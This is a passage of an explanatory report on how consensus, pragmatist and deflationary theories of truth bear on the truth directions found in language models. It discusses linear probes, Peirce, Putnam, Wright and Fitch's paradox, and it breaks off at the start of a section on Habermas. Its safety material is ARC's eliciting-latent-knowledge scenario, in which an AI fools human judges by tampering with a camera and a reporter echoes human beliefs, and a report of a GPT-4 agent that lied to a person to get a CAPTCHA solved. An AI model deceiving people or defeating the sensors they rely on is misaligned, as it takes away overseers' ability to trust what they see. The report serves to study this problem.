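# Consensus, Pragmatist and Deflationary Theories of Truth and the Truth Representations of Language Models

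## Background: truth inside language models and the main theories of truth

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a huge body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Such models answer questions fluently whether or not their answers are true. Since the early 2020s, researchers have therefore studied the numbers that a model computes while producing an answer. They have found patterns in these numbers that separate true statements from false ones. Such a pattern is usually called a truth direction.

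A truth direction could help people detect falsehoods they would never spot themselves if it responds to how things are, but it can only reflect their own opinions if it responds to what people say about how things are. Experiments can help distinguish these possibilities, but the answer also depends on what "true" means, which philosophers disagree about. Some hold that truth is what people would agree on after enough inquiry or free enough discussion. Others hold that truth does not depend on agreement, and still others deny that truth has any nature to argue about.

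### From a sentence to a truth direction

A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then updates these lists in a series of layers. At each layer, the update to a token's list draws on the lists for the tokens before it, so in "The city of Chicago is in Canada" the numbers for "Canada" come to carry information about Chicago as well. These numbers are the model's activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. They used the activations for the statement's final token, its full stop, because only those can carry information about the whole statement.

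Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked in the same place because of an experiment. They gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and had it complete a verdict, TRUE or FALSE. Then they copied in activations from a run in which the city was Toronto, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far each swap pushed the verdict towards TRUE. Swaps had an effect over the city's name, over the end of the statement, and at the last position, where the model is about to output its verdict. They suggested that the activations over the end of the statement store whether it is true.

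To read such information out, researchers use a probe: a small classifier that they train to read a property, such as truth, from a model's activations. The linear kind goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and it computes very little. Let *h* be the activation list for a statement, *μ* the average list over all the training statements, and *w* a list of weights, one for each number in *h*. The probe outputs

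*P*(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The formula subtracts the average, multiplies each resulting number by its weight, adds the products, and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A threshold of one half turns this value into a verdict, which is equivalent to checking whether the weighted sum is above zero.

Researchers find the weights *w* by collecting statements whose truth value they know, recording the activations, and adjusting *w* until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Marks and Tegmark also calculated *w* directly, by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, that true statements averaged (3, 5), and that an equal number of false ones averaged (−1, 5). The overall average is then (1, 5) and *w* is (4, 0). Subtracting the overall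 average from a new statement's activations of (2, 9) leaves (1, 4). The weighted sum is 4 and the output is about 0.98, so the verdict is "true". The second number, which might vary with the topic of the sentence, doesn't affect the output because its weight is 0.

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and *w* is an arrow in that space, called the truth direction. The further along this arrow a statement's activations lie, the higher its score. Speaking of a single truth direction is a simplification. Each layer has its own arrow, and Poulis and colleagues found that an arrow from an early layer can get negated sentences exactly backwards. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from evidence that truth and negation together take up at least two dimensions.

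In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe one way a program that predicts text could come to represent truth. They built a one-layer version of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and trained it on text in which true statements appeared with other true statements and false statements with other false ones. A network that registers which kind of text it is processing will predict the next words better. Their network first memorized individual facts, and learned to separate true from false along a line only after much longer training. But the explanation would work equally well with "what this writer's circle believes" in place of "true", because writers who share a mistake will state it alongside the truths they share.

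The training data for most probes leave the same gap. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial sentences such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". They could rule out that their probes merely picked up likely wording. After "The city of Paris is not in", for instance, the country that the model rates most probable is France, which makes the sentence false. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds that a classifier that sees only the wording does little better than chance on most such datasets. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that they could not rule out that the probes had found something like "widely believed" or "believed by educated people", which coincide with the truth on their sentences.

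### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The Alignment Research Center, which works on making powerful AI systems safe, had already described the same gap in a setting with much higher stakes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The system's core is a model called the predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good. The system then searches over many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage would get the best judgement.

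Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the camera's picture. But a sequence that interferes with the camera can produce just as good a picture as one that stops the thief. In Astral Codex Ten's retelling, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leaves with the real one.

To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond because of the photograph, the predictor has to represent the photograph somehow. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge because it shapes the predictor's output without appearing in it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. The obvious approach is to attach a second output, called a reporter, to the predictor's internal computation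 and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

People have to supply the training answers, and they can do so only when they can tell what happened. One could, for example, train the reporter while a weak AI runs the vault, because any viewer would notice that AI's attempts at tampering, and hope that the reporter still answers correctly when a stronger AI takes over. Christiano and colleagues show how this can fail by describing two reporters that training might produce.

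They suppose that predictor and human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what and probabilities show how strongly. The two nets need not share any variables. The predictor's might have one for every point in space, recording what is at that point, while the human's has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". A **direct translator** works out the human's variable from the predictor's. It finds the point where the diamond is, checks which of the human's places contains that point, and answers with that place. A **human simulator** takes only the action sequence and the footage from the predictor's net, runs the human's inference on them, and gives the conclusion that a human would reach. With the photograph over the lens, the direct translator answers that the diamond is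 gone and the human simulator answers that it is there.

Training cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. A question gets into the training set only if people can work out the right answer from the footage and the actions, so on these questions the answer a person would give is the true one. The direct translator gives the true answer (so far as the predictor has it right) and the human simulator gives the answer a person would give, so they match on every question in the set and differ only on questions that nobody could label. Their training error is therefore identical, and since the training procedure only reduces that error, nothing in the data favors either one. But if people get even one training answer wrong, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the direct translator.

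A probe trained on sentences about cities has the same problem as the reporter, because a direction that tracks whether a sentence is true and a direction that tracks whether people would say it fit the labels equally well. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* identifies the core difficulty as mapping from an AI's model of the world to a human's. A truth direction is a very small mapping of this kind, which turns thousands of numbers into one human word.

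### Four questions about one statement

One can ask four questions about any statement *p*: whether *p* is so, whether the model believes *p*, whether people would say *p*, and whether people would agree on *p* under better conditions than their current ones. For "Paris is in France" all four answers are yes, which makes the sentence easy to label but useless for distinguishing between the questions.

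Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, use "believes" as shorthand for how truth probes score a statement and how far the model's output stands by it when challenged. They take no position on whether models literally have beliefs. This report uses the same shorthand. A probe can only read out what training has put into the model, which is not a record of the truth as such. Asking whether a truth direction tracks truth therefore means asking how it scores statements when the facts differ from people's opinions and the model has the information to register the difference.

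What people say varies by population and time, so an actual consensus is always that of a specified population at a specified time. An idealized consensus is what people would agree on if inquiry or discussion took place under better conditions. Those conditions have to be specified because different ones can lead to different answers.

The first two questions, what is so and what the speaker believes, separate truthfulness from honesty. A speaker is truthful when what they say is so, and honest when it matches what they believe. A physicist who taught a mistaken theory in good faith was honest but not truthful. A guard who believes the diamond is gone, but tells the owner it is safe to calm him, is dishonest, yet truthful by accident if the diamond is still there.

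A language model can be untruthful and dishonest at once. Marks and Tegmark cite an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep robots out, by claiming to be a person with poor eyesight. The agent's written reasoning included the plan to make up an excuse. Of the two reporters in the vault story, the direct translator is honest about the predictor's beliefs, so it is truthful exactly as far as the predictor is right. The human simulator is truthful wherever people are right, but it is honest only by coincidence, because the predictor's beliefs play almost no part in its answers.

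### Theories of truth in brief

**Correspondence.** The correspondence theory holds that a statement is true because it fits how the world is, whatever anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) describes an early twentieth-century version in which this fit is a matter of structure. The belief that the singer Samuel Ramey sings is true because the world contains a fact made up of Ramey and singing, and the belief that he dances is false if the world contains no fact made up of Ramey and dancing. Many later versions do without facts and use only the relation between words and things.

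**Pragmatism.** The American pragmatists tied truth to inquiry and usefulness. As Klemick's *Of Hopes and Hinges* formulates his view, Charles Sanders Peirce held that people would believe a true hypothesis if they inquired into it long enough and well enough. The truth that Caesar crossed the Rubicon would then consist in further study continuing to force that conclusion on us. Scholars dispute whether Peirce meant this as a definition of truth. William James, the other founding figure, focused on what true beliefs are good for, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) associates him with a definition of truth in terms of utility.

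**Consensus.** A consensus theory explains truth in terms of agreement reached in discussion, whereas Peirce explained it in terms of the outcome of research. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed the best-known version in the early 1970s and later gave it up. On this view, to call a statement true is to claim that everyone who could join the discussion would come to agree with it if they were swayed only by the better argument.

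**Deflationism.** Deflationists think that the equivalence schema, "'*p*' is true if and only if *p*", captures all, or nearly all, there is to say about truth. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deflationism (2021), the theories above all mistakenly assume that truth has a nature for philosophers to analyse. The schema is also compatible with other theories of truth. In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski required any adequate theory of truth for a language to imply every instance of it, and a correspondence theorist can accept all those instances and still want to know what makes them hold.

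Epistemic theories define truth in terms of belief, justification or agreement, whether actual or idealized. Habermas's early view is one, and so is Peirce's if he meant it as a definition. On these views, asking whether *p* is true is the same as asking whether people would agree on *p* under better conditions, so a truth direction that tracked ideal agreement would be tracking truth itself. Correspondence theorists treat these as separate questions, even if the answers nearly always match.

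### Four test cases

Four statements pull these questions apart in different ways.

| Statement | Actual consensus | Idealized consensus | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish forget things within seconds. | Many people today would say yes. | No. Simple trials with goldfish settle it. | False |
| The luminiferous aether transmits light waves. | Physicists in 1882 would say yes. | No. Later inquiry dropped the aether. | False |
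| The number of birds in Rome on the day Caesar died was even. | Nobody has a view. | No agreement, if the evidence is gone. | True or false, and nobody can find out which |
| The diamond is in the vault. (The camera shows it; a thief has taken it.) | People who watch the footage say yes. | Yes from the footage alone; no with access to the vault. | False |

The idea that goldfish have very short memories is a **popular misconception**. Trained goldfish remember what they learned for weeks or longer. Because the wrong answer is widely believed and the right one is published, a model trained on internet text has probably processed both.

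The aether, a medium thought to fill space and carry light as air carries sound, is a harder case because it is a **discarded expert belief**. In 1882 the best-informed physicists had good reasons to believe in it, so a rule like "trust what educated people believe" would have given the wrong answer. Sturgeon and colleagues use the aether sentence in experiments where a model plays Charles Darwin in 1882. They compare statements that the character would have believed but that are false today with false statements on the same topics that he would have rejected. Since all the statements are false today, the two groups differ only in whether people believed them at the time.

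The goldfish and aether sentences are false both in fact and according to idealized consensus. A probe that scores them as false therefore departs from the actual consensus of the public today about goldfish and of physicists in 1882 about the aether, but the score doesn't show whether the probe tracks the facts or what careful inquirers end up believing. For the aether sentence, it may simply track the actual consensus of physicists now.

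The number of Caesar's birds is a **lost fact**. At a given hour and within given city limits, there was a definite number of birds, odd or even, but no amount of inquiry will recover it. Peirce saw the difficulty and wrote in 1878 of "the buried secrets" and the lost books of the ancients. A modern example, which Klemick takes from the philosopher Cheryl Misak, is how many times Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945. If a statement is true only if inquirers would end up believing it, then neither "the number was even" nor "the number was odd" is true, which most people find very hard to accept. Truth and idealized consensus do differ here, but an experimenter can't use such cases to test a probe because there is no label to score it against.

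The last case, the **missing diamond**, is the only one of the four in which idealized consensus has no entry until we specify what evidence the ideal inquirers have. Suppose they have only the footage, and the tampering is so perfect that the footage is the same whether or not the diamond is there. Any verdict they base on the footage must then also be the same in both situations, and more time, more patience and freer discussion cannot change this. Unless they have some reason to suspect the camera, they will agree that the diamond is in the vault, which is the same error the human simulator makes. Even the most suspicious among them could do no better than suspend judgement.

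Better reasoning helps when the evidence contains a clue. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who runs the vault and fools the other viewers by exploiting one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. An ordinary viewer thinks of three of the hundred, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulated an ideal viewer, who checks for all hundred, would catch the trick. But they then let the AI use an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The ideal viewer would miss this attack, and so would a viewer whose AI assistants had advanced human science as far as a realistic budget allows. The reporter is still a human simulator in each case, even though the human it simulates is wiser.

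If the inquirers entered the vault, they would find an empty pedestal and a photograph taped to a lens. They would agree that the diamond is gone, which is also what the direct translator reports. This would take more evidence but no greater intelligence. They could also reach the same answer without entering. The predictor works from earlier footage and the list of actions, so inquirers who had the same list and understood the actions' effects well enough to match the predictor could work out that the diamond was gone. "What people would agree on under better conditions" thus covers at least two improvements, in evidence and in understanding, and someone who claims that a truth direction tracks idealized consensus has to say how much of each the ideal inquirers get.

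The chance to check the vault can also be lost. If the building burns down before anyone looks inside, and the thief is never caught, the fact about where the diamond was that night can no longer be recovered, like the fact about the birds.

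## Argument: truth as what inquiry would settle on

Peirce approached truth through the practical question of how people settle their opinions. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he describes doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to leave and belief as a calm one that guides their actions. He calls this struggle inquiry. A firm belief ends the struggle whether it is true or false, so the wish to stop doubting can't by itself lead people to the truth. Whether they reach it depends on their method, and Peirce compares four.

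Someone who follows the method of tenacity picks an answer and avoids whatever might disturb it. This works until they meet people who think differently and suspect that those people's opinions are as good as their own. Under the method of authority, a state or church teaches one doctrine and punishes dissent. Peirce notes that massacring dissenters can settle a country's opinion very effectively. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and some people will notice that other countries and other centuries taught other doctrines. They realize that they hold their beliefs only because of where and when they grew up. Under the a priori method, people talk freely and adopt whatever they find "agreeable to reason". Peirce thought that this turns inquiry into something like taste, which follows fashion, and that this is why metaphysicians have never reached lasting agreement.

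Peirce endorses only the method of science, in which something outside human thinking causes our beliefs. It assumes that real things exist, that their properties don't depend on what we think of them, and that they affect our senses in regular ways. Anyone who has enough experience and reasons enough about it will therefore reach the same conclusion.

Authority can make everyone agree, and fashion can for a while, but Peirce doesn't count either kind of agreement as a sign of truth, because he cares about what produced the agreement. If a truth direction matched whatever a population had learned at school, there would be no grounds for saying that it tracked truth in his sense, even if everyone in that population agreed.

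In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce turns this into an account of what "true" means. His rule is that to understand a concept, we should consider what practical effects we expect from the things it applies to. To call something hard is to expect that many other substances won't scratch it. Real things affect us by causing beliefs, so he asks what distinguishes those beliefs from fictions. His example is measuring the speed of light. One person works it out from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use laboratory methods. Their first results may differ, but as they improve their methods, the results move towards a single value. Peirce concludes that by the truth we mean "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". By "fated" he means only that the agreement is sure to happen, as we are all fated to die.

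Peirce saw that defining truth by agreement seems to make reality depend on what people think. He answers that reality depends on where investigation leads, which no finite number of people can change by thinking otherwise. He even grants that humanity might accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the species lasts. The proposition would still be false if another species, able and willing to investigate, would reach a different conclusion.

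### From "will" to "would"

If truth is the opinion that investigators will reach, then what is true depends on whether they have time to reach it. Peirce's 1877 essay, as first printed in the series *Illustrations of the Logic of Science*, required a method by which everyone's ultimate conclusion "shall be the same". A revised text adds "or would be the same if inquiry were sufficiently persisted in". Peirce also used the conditional in 1901, when he tied truth to the limit towards which endless investigation would tend to bring scientific belief. On the conditional version, the same statements would be true even if humanity died out tomorrow.

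But Peirce had earlier denied that there are facts about what would happen. In 1878 he imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. He said that calling this diamond soft would be an awkward way of speaking but not a false one, because what would occur in circumstances that never arise "is not a question of fact". If that were right, there would also be no fact about what inquirers would have concluded if they had continued, and his later account of truth depends on such facts.

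Peirce changed his mind about this too. Gaspard's *From Really Being to Being Represented* describes how he came to hold that real possibilities are as real as actual things, and treats this as central to his view of truth. Trujillo Amaya's *El cambio modal de Ch. S. Peirce* (2014) also gives possibility a fundamental role in pragmaticism, Peirce's name for his mature version of pragmatism. On the later view, the diamond in the cotton was hard all along because it would have resisted a scratch. Similarly, "Goldfish forget things within seconds" would be false even if nobody had ever tested a goldfish. The drawback is that truth now depends on facts about events that never happen.

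### What we commit ourselves to when we assert something

Cheryl Misak, a contemporary philosopher who defends Peirce, describes a true belief as one that "would withstand doubt, were we to inquire as far as we fruitfully could". No further evidence or argument would overturn it. A belief about goldfish, for example, only has to survive whatever inquiry into goldfish could turn up. Her account doesn't require everyone to agree, or inquiry as a whole to reach an end.

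According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pragmatic theories, Misak offers this as an elucidation of truth, an account of the concept's role in practice, rather than a definition. Her argument starts from the fact that to assert that *p* is true is simply to assert *p*, so we can learn about truth from the obligations people take on when they assert things. These are obligations to give reasons, to say what follows from their claim, and to consider how someone could check it. Someone who says that the diamond is in the vault has to accept that an empty pedestal would count against the claim, even if they have only looked at the camera.

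Huw Price, who defends a similar view, imagines people who can criticize assertions only for being insincere or for going beyond the speaker's evidence. Suppose that one of them, a physicist in 1882, sincerely asserts on good evidence that the aether exists, and another, with different evidence, sincerely denies it. Neither has broken either rule, so they have nothing to argue about and are merely "comparing notes", a phrase the philosopher Frank Ramsey used in the 1920s. They have a disagreement to resolve only if at least one of them can be wrong despite being sincere and having good evidence. Price and Misak think that the concept of truth supplies this further standard.

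Critics object that an account of how we use and recognize truth is incomplete unless it also explains what truth is. Susan Haack replies that pragmatists would never have accepted a sharp division between defining a concept and giving criteria for it, since they explain meaning by use. This may answer the objection, but it doesn't show that truth is idealized consensus. On Misak's reading, if a truth direction were shown to track idealized consensus, it would track what we commit ourselves to when we call something true. Researchers would still need to argue that nothing can be true without being open to such inquiry.

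Peirce tied truth to an indefinite future of inquiry, but William James and John Dewey tied it to results that people can already experience, so they drew the line between true and false beliefs differently. James wrote in 1907 that "it is useful because it is true" and "it is true because it is useful" mean exactly the same, though he meant useful in the long run and on the whole. Bertrand Russell and others objected that some false beliefs are useful and some true ones are useless. For instance, the diamond's owner might sleep better for falsely believing it safe. Dewey looked to what inquiry has already established and came to prefer the term "warranted assertibility" to "truth". He reserved "true" and "false" for the results of controlled inquiry, so an untested hypothesis is neither. Read literally, this means that the aether sentence met his standard in 1882 if the best methods of the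 time supported it, whereas Peirce can say that the physicists were mistaken even if they had done everything right.

### Facts that nobody can recover

Peirce knew that lost facts, such as the number of Caesar's birds, are a problem for anyone who equates truth with the outcome of inquiry. He replied that, for any clear question, we can't rule out that investigation would answer it if carried far enough. He pointed out that a few years earlier no one would have thought we could find out what the stars are made of, and that no one can guess what science would achieve in a million or a billion years.

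This is a good reason not to give up on a question too early, but it doesn't show that every question has a discoverable answer. Starlight carries information about what stars are made of, and people only had to learn how to read it. But there may be no trace of the birds left to read, and if the last one disappeared before science began, a billion years of science would not help. Peirce himself writes in an early manuscript that the conclusion we finally reach "ultimately depends entirely upon the observations", and that no argument can reveal a wholly new fact without new evidence.

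Changing "will" to "would" allows a better reply. If enough observers had stood in the streets of Rome that day, they would have counted the birds and agreed on the number. On this reading, the ideal inquirers aren't limited to the evidence that survives today. This gives the intuitively right result for the birds, as long as the observers wouldn't have frightened any away. It also makes the theory much less about human opinion, because the inquirers have evidence that no real person has or could still obtain.

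Another reply gives up equating truth with the outcome of inquiry. In the 1878 text that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Peirce describes followers of science as "fully persuaded" that investigation will answer every question they apply it to. In another version, he describes them as animated by "a cheerful hope". A hope can guide research even if it isn't fulfilled for every question. Klemick discusses a related proposal by Andrew Howat, who treats Peirce's claim that enough inquiry would lead us to every truth as a hinge proposition. The term comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared some beliefs to the hinges on which a door turns, because inquirers must hold them fixed to investigate anything else. On Howat's reading, Peirce's claim doesn't tell us what truth consists in. This avoids the objection about the birds, but it also removes the reason to think that a reporter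 that tracks idealized consensus must track truth.

### "Ideal inquiry never takes place"

Another objection concerns statements about inquiry itself. Robert Shope described the general mistake in 1978 and called it the conditional fallacy, and Alvin Plantinga used an argument of this kind against epistemic theories of truth in 1982. Suppose that *p* is true if and only if inquirers would agree on *p* if ideal inquiry took place. Now let *p* be the statement "Ideal inquiry never takes place".

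The statement "ideal inquiry never takes place" is probably true, since people have limited time and other things to do. If it is true, the definition implies that inquirers would agree on it if ideal inquiry took place. But inquirers that well informed would surely notice that ideal inquiry was taking place, and they would reject the statement. By the definition, the statement is therefore not true, and so ideal inquiry does take place at some time. Nobody should be able to prove this from the meaning of the word "true", without evidence about how long people will survive or what they will do.

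The problem is that the conditions under which the inquirers judge the statement also change whether it is true. The same happens with "Nobody ever inspects the vault." Inspecting the vault is an excellent way to find out about the diamond, but it can't confirm that nobody ever inspects the vault, because the inspection itself makes that false.

One could avoid the problem by applying the definition only to situations in which ideal inquiry takes place, but it would then imply nothing about truth in our situation if ours isn't one of them. One could also have the ideal inquirers judge our situation instead of theirs. They could then consistently agree that ideal inquiry never takes place in our world, provided that people in a merely possible situation can know about ours, which philosophers dispute. Misak's version is less exposed to the problem because it doesn't require inquiry to be ideal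 in every respect. People today could investigate whether humanity will ever complete its inquiries, find strong evidence that it won't, and never have reason to change their minds.

### Fitch's argument: from knowable truths to known ones

Someone who gives up on a single ideal inquiry may still want to hold that every truth is knowable, meaning that somebody could know it at some time. A short proof seems to show that if every truth is knowable, then every truth is in fact known by somebody at some time. The logician Alonzo Church sent an early version to Frederic Fitch in an anonymous referee's report in 1945, and Fitch published the proof in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) lists Peirce's and Putnam's theories among those the proof arguably threatens.

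Let K*p* mean that somebody at some time knows *p*. For example, let *p* be "The number of birds was even", and suppose that *p* is true.

1. Assume that every truth is knowable: for any statement *q*, if *q*, then possibly K*q*.
2. Assume also that nobody ever finds out about the birds. Then *p* is true and K*p* is false, so "*p* and not K*p*" is a truth.
3. By step 1, somebody could know this truth: possibly K(*p* and not K*p*).
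4. Imagine that somebody does. Anyone who knows that two things are both so knows each of them, which gives K*p* and also K(not K*p*).
5. Nobody can know something false, so K(not K*p*) implies not K*p*.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give K*p* and not K*p*, a contradiction. The reasoning used no facts about any particular situation, so there is no possible situation in which somebody knows "*p* and not K*p*".
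7. This contradicts step 3. Anyone who keeps the first assumption must therefore drop the second, and the same goes for every other truth. If *p*, then K*p*: somebody at some time knows it.

Nobody can know both that the number was even and that nobody ever knows it, because knowing the first part would make the second part false. Peirce wrote of opinion, not knowledge, but his view still faces a similar problem, since philosophers have constructed related paradoxes by replacing "It is known that" with "It is rationally believed that".

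Timothy Williamson pointed out in 1982 that step 7 relies on classical logic. Intuitionistic logic does not allow the step from "it is not the case that not *p*" to *p*. A defender of knowability who adopts it can accept "there is no truth that nobody ever knows" without accepting "for every truth, somebody knows it". But they still have to accept that if nobody ever knows *p*, then *p* is not the case. So if nobody ever knows whether the number of birds was even, they must conclude both that it was not even and that it is not the case that it was not even, which is a contradiction. The defender must therefore deny that there are questions nobody ever settles, although they may still say that not every question gets settled. Most philosophers who have written on the paradox find this reply unsatisfying on its own.

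Dorothy Edgington's reply keeps classical logic and changes the claim about knowability. On her version, if *p* is true in our actual situation, then in some possible situation, perhaps a different one, somebody could know that *p* is true in ours. If nobody counted the birds in the actual Rome and their number was even, observers who counted them in another possible Rome would know that it was even in the actual one. Williamson asks how these observers could think about our situation in particular, since they have no causal contact with it and their word "actual" refers to their own situation. Edgington answers that they can if their situation shares the relevant part of its causal history with ours, up to the point where somebody in theirs decides to count.

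Neil Tennant restricts the principle, claiming only that a truth is knowable if supposing that somebody knows it involves no contradiction. This excludes "*p* and not K*p*". Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig object that he has given no reason for the restriction except that it avoids the paradox. Tennant replies that the restricted principle is the one worth arguing about. Fitch's proof doesn't address whether a truth that meets his condition could still be unknowable, which is a substantive dispute.

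Philosophers disagree about whether the proof goes wrong, and where. Williamson calls it an embarrassment to certain theories but sees nothing paradoxical in it. The proof makes it hard to define truth, without qualifications, as what people could know, but its counterexamples are all about our own ignorance. Statements about goldfish or the aether raise no such problem, and a probe could pass every test on ordinary statements of fact whether or not anyone solves Fitch's paradox.

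### Putnam's ideal conditions and Wright's superassertibility

In the 1980s Hilary Putnam defended a view close to Peirce's, though he said he admired the classical pragmatists without accepting their theories of truth. He identified truth with idealized rational acceptability: a statement is true if people would be justified in asserting it under ideal conditions. Truth is then "independent of justification here and now, but not independent of all justification". The evidence of 1882 might have justified belief in the aether, but ideal conditions would not. Putnam wanted truth to be objective without what he called a "God's Eye" view of the world, from which one could compare our theories with a world that no theory has described. (He also had an argument from mathematical logic that no such comparison could fix what our words refer to.)

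He gave up the view in the mid-1990s, partly because he couldn't explain what makes conditions ideal. Identifying the ideal conditions from outside all our theories would require the God's-eye view he had rejected. If we instead identify them from within our current theory, we are using that theory to assess its own reliability, which is circular.

The missing diamond is an example. Watching clear, well-lit footage for as long as one likes is a good way to judge whether the diamond is in the vault if the camera is working properly, but not if somebody has taped a photograph over the lens. To know whether the conditions are good enough, we need to know facts about the vault of the same kind as those we were trying to find out. Putnam moved to what he called natural realism, on which we perceive things in the world directly and true empirical statements "correspond to states of affairs that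 actually obtain". He didn't extend this to every true statement, and thought that ethical statements, for example, could be true without corresponding to anything in the same way.

Crispin Wright avoids ideal conditions by appealing to superassertibility. A statement is superassertible if somebody could obtain a justification for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and any improvement in our information. We start from an ordinary justification and ask whether anything would ever defeat it, so we don't need to describe a perfect final state. This is close to Misak's account. Wright does not call himself a pragmatist, but he thinks superassertibility expresses what pragmatists wanted as well as any rival does.

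But if the vault burns down before anyone enters it, a justification can survive because all the evidence against it is gone. Suppose the footage is safe in another building, nobody has any reason to doubt it, and the thief never talks. The footage justifies saying that the diamond was in the vault that night, and no information that anyone could now obtain would defeat this justification. If superassertibility depends only on what people could still learn, a false statement counts as superassertible. This is worse than the case of the birds, where inquirers merely fail to reach a verdict. Wright could reply that the possible improvements include an inspection that somebody could have made before the fire. But then superassertibility again depends on the evidence that was available at the right place and time, much of which real people never get.

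### A reporter that answers as inquirers would in the end

Suppose that engineers could build a reporter that answers each question as people would at the end of a sufficiently long and careful inquiry. It would not be a human simulator. A simulator of an ordinary member of the public might repeat the misconception about goldfish, and a simulator of a physicist in 1882 would affirm the aether, but the end-of-inquiry reporter would reject both. A simulator of the best scientists alive today would also differ from it, because those scientists presumably hold some beliefs that later research will overturn.

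An end-of-inquiry reporter would not automatically be a direct translator either, because a direct translator passes on the predictor's mistakes. If engineers trained a predictor only on texts from before 1882, it might well represent the aether as real, and its direct translator would report that the aether is real. Inquirers at the end of inquiry would know that it isn't, but a reporter attached to this predictor couldn't draw on their discoveries. At most, it could work out what excellent reasoners would conclude from the information inside the predictor. An end-of-inquiry reporter that someone could build would therefore depend on what the predictor has learned and how much of it the imagined inquirers may use.

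For the missing diamond, the answer depends on the second of these. If the tampering is perfect, inquirers who have only the footage will agree with the human simulator however long they continue, because they have no new observations, which is the reason Peirce gives in his manuscript. Peirce would hardly call this inquiry carried far enough. His scientific method requires real things to shape our beliefs, and with a photograph over the lens, the diamond no longer affects what the viewers see. Inquirers who may enter the vault or examine the camera will agree with the direct translator, provided the predictor is right.

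This extra evidence is difficult to specify in advance. One could list particular checks, such as a second camera and a monthly inspection, but a capable enough thief or AI system could defeat every check on the list. One could instead allow "whatever evidence would reveal the tampering", but this uses the truth about the tampering to define the conditions that were supposed to define truth, which is Putnam's problem again. Allowing every observation that anyone could have made, anywhere and at any time, avoids both difficulties and makes idealized consensus match the truth in nearly every ordinary case. But nobody could collect all those observations to label a training set, so the definition would not give engineers a way to train the reporter.

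The end-of-inquiry reporter would have no answer about Caesar's birds if the inquirers had to rely on surviving evidence. That would be reasonable for a question nobody can settle, as long as people didn't conclude that the number of birds was neither even nor odd. The reporter would also have no good answer to "The number was even and nobody ever knows it", even if the predictor somehow had the information, because anyone who learned this from the reporter would make it false. Nobody could list all such questions beforehand, because people are, as Peirce said, bad at predicting what later inquirers will be able to find out.

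The case of the burnt vault matters more in practice. The predictor may still represent the diamond as having left the building before the fire, even though every other trace of the theft is gone. If the imagined inquirers aren't allowed to look inside the predictor, they will go on believing the footage, and the reporter will repeat their mistake. If they are allowed to, the fact about the diamond isn't lost, because the predictor's activations are evidence of it. But the inquirers would then have to work out what the predictor represents from those activations, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge that the reporter was supposed to solve.

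## Argument: truth as agreement under ideal conditions of discussion

Peirce expected inquirers to agree because the same world affects all of them. Jürgen Habermas started from how people talk to one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* places him in the second generation of the Frankfurt School of social critics. In 1962 he described eighteenth-century salons as places where people met as equals to discuss matters of common concern, free of social and economic pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, real salons probably never lived up to this ideal, but he later used it as a standard for politics and morality. He used a similar ideal to explain truth in several texts from 1971 and in the 1973 essay "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth").

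### Claims that a speaker has to back up

Suppose a guard tells the diamond's owner, "The diamond is in the vault." On Habermas's account, the guard claims that the statement is true, that it is right for him to tell her this in this situation, and that he sincerely believes it. The owner can challenge any of these claims. She could ask for evidence, object that guards shouldn't discuss the diamond on an open phone line, or suspect that he only wants to calm her down. Habermas at first listed a fourth claim, that the words are intelligible, but *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth* (Ueda, 2020) notes that he has named only three since 1981. English translations sometimes call sincerity "truthfulness", although a sincere guard can be wrong about the diamond.

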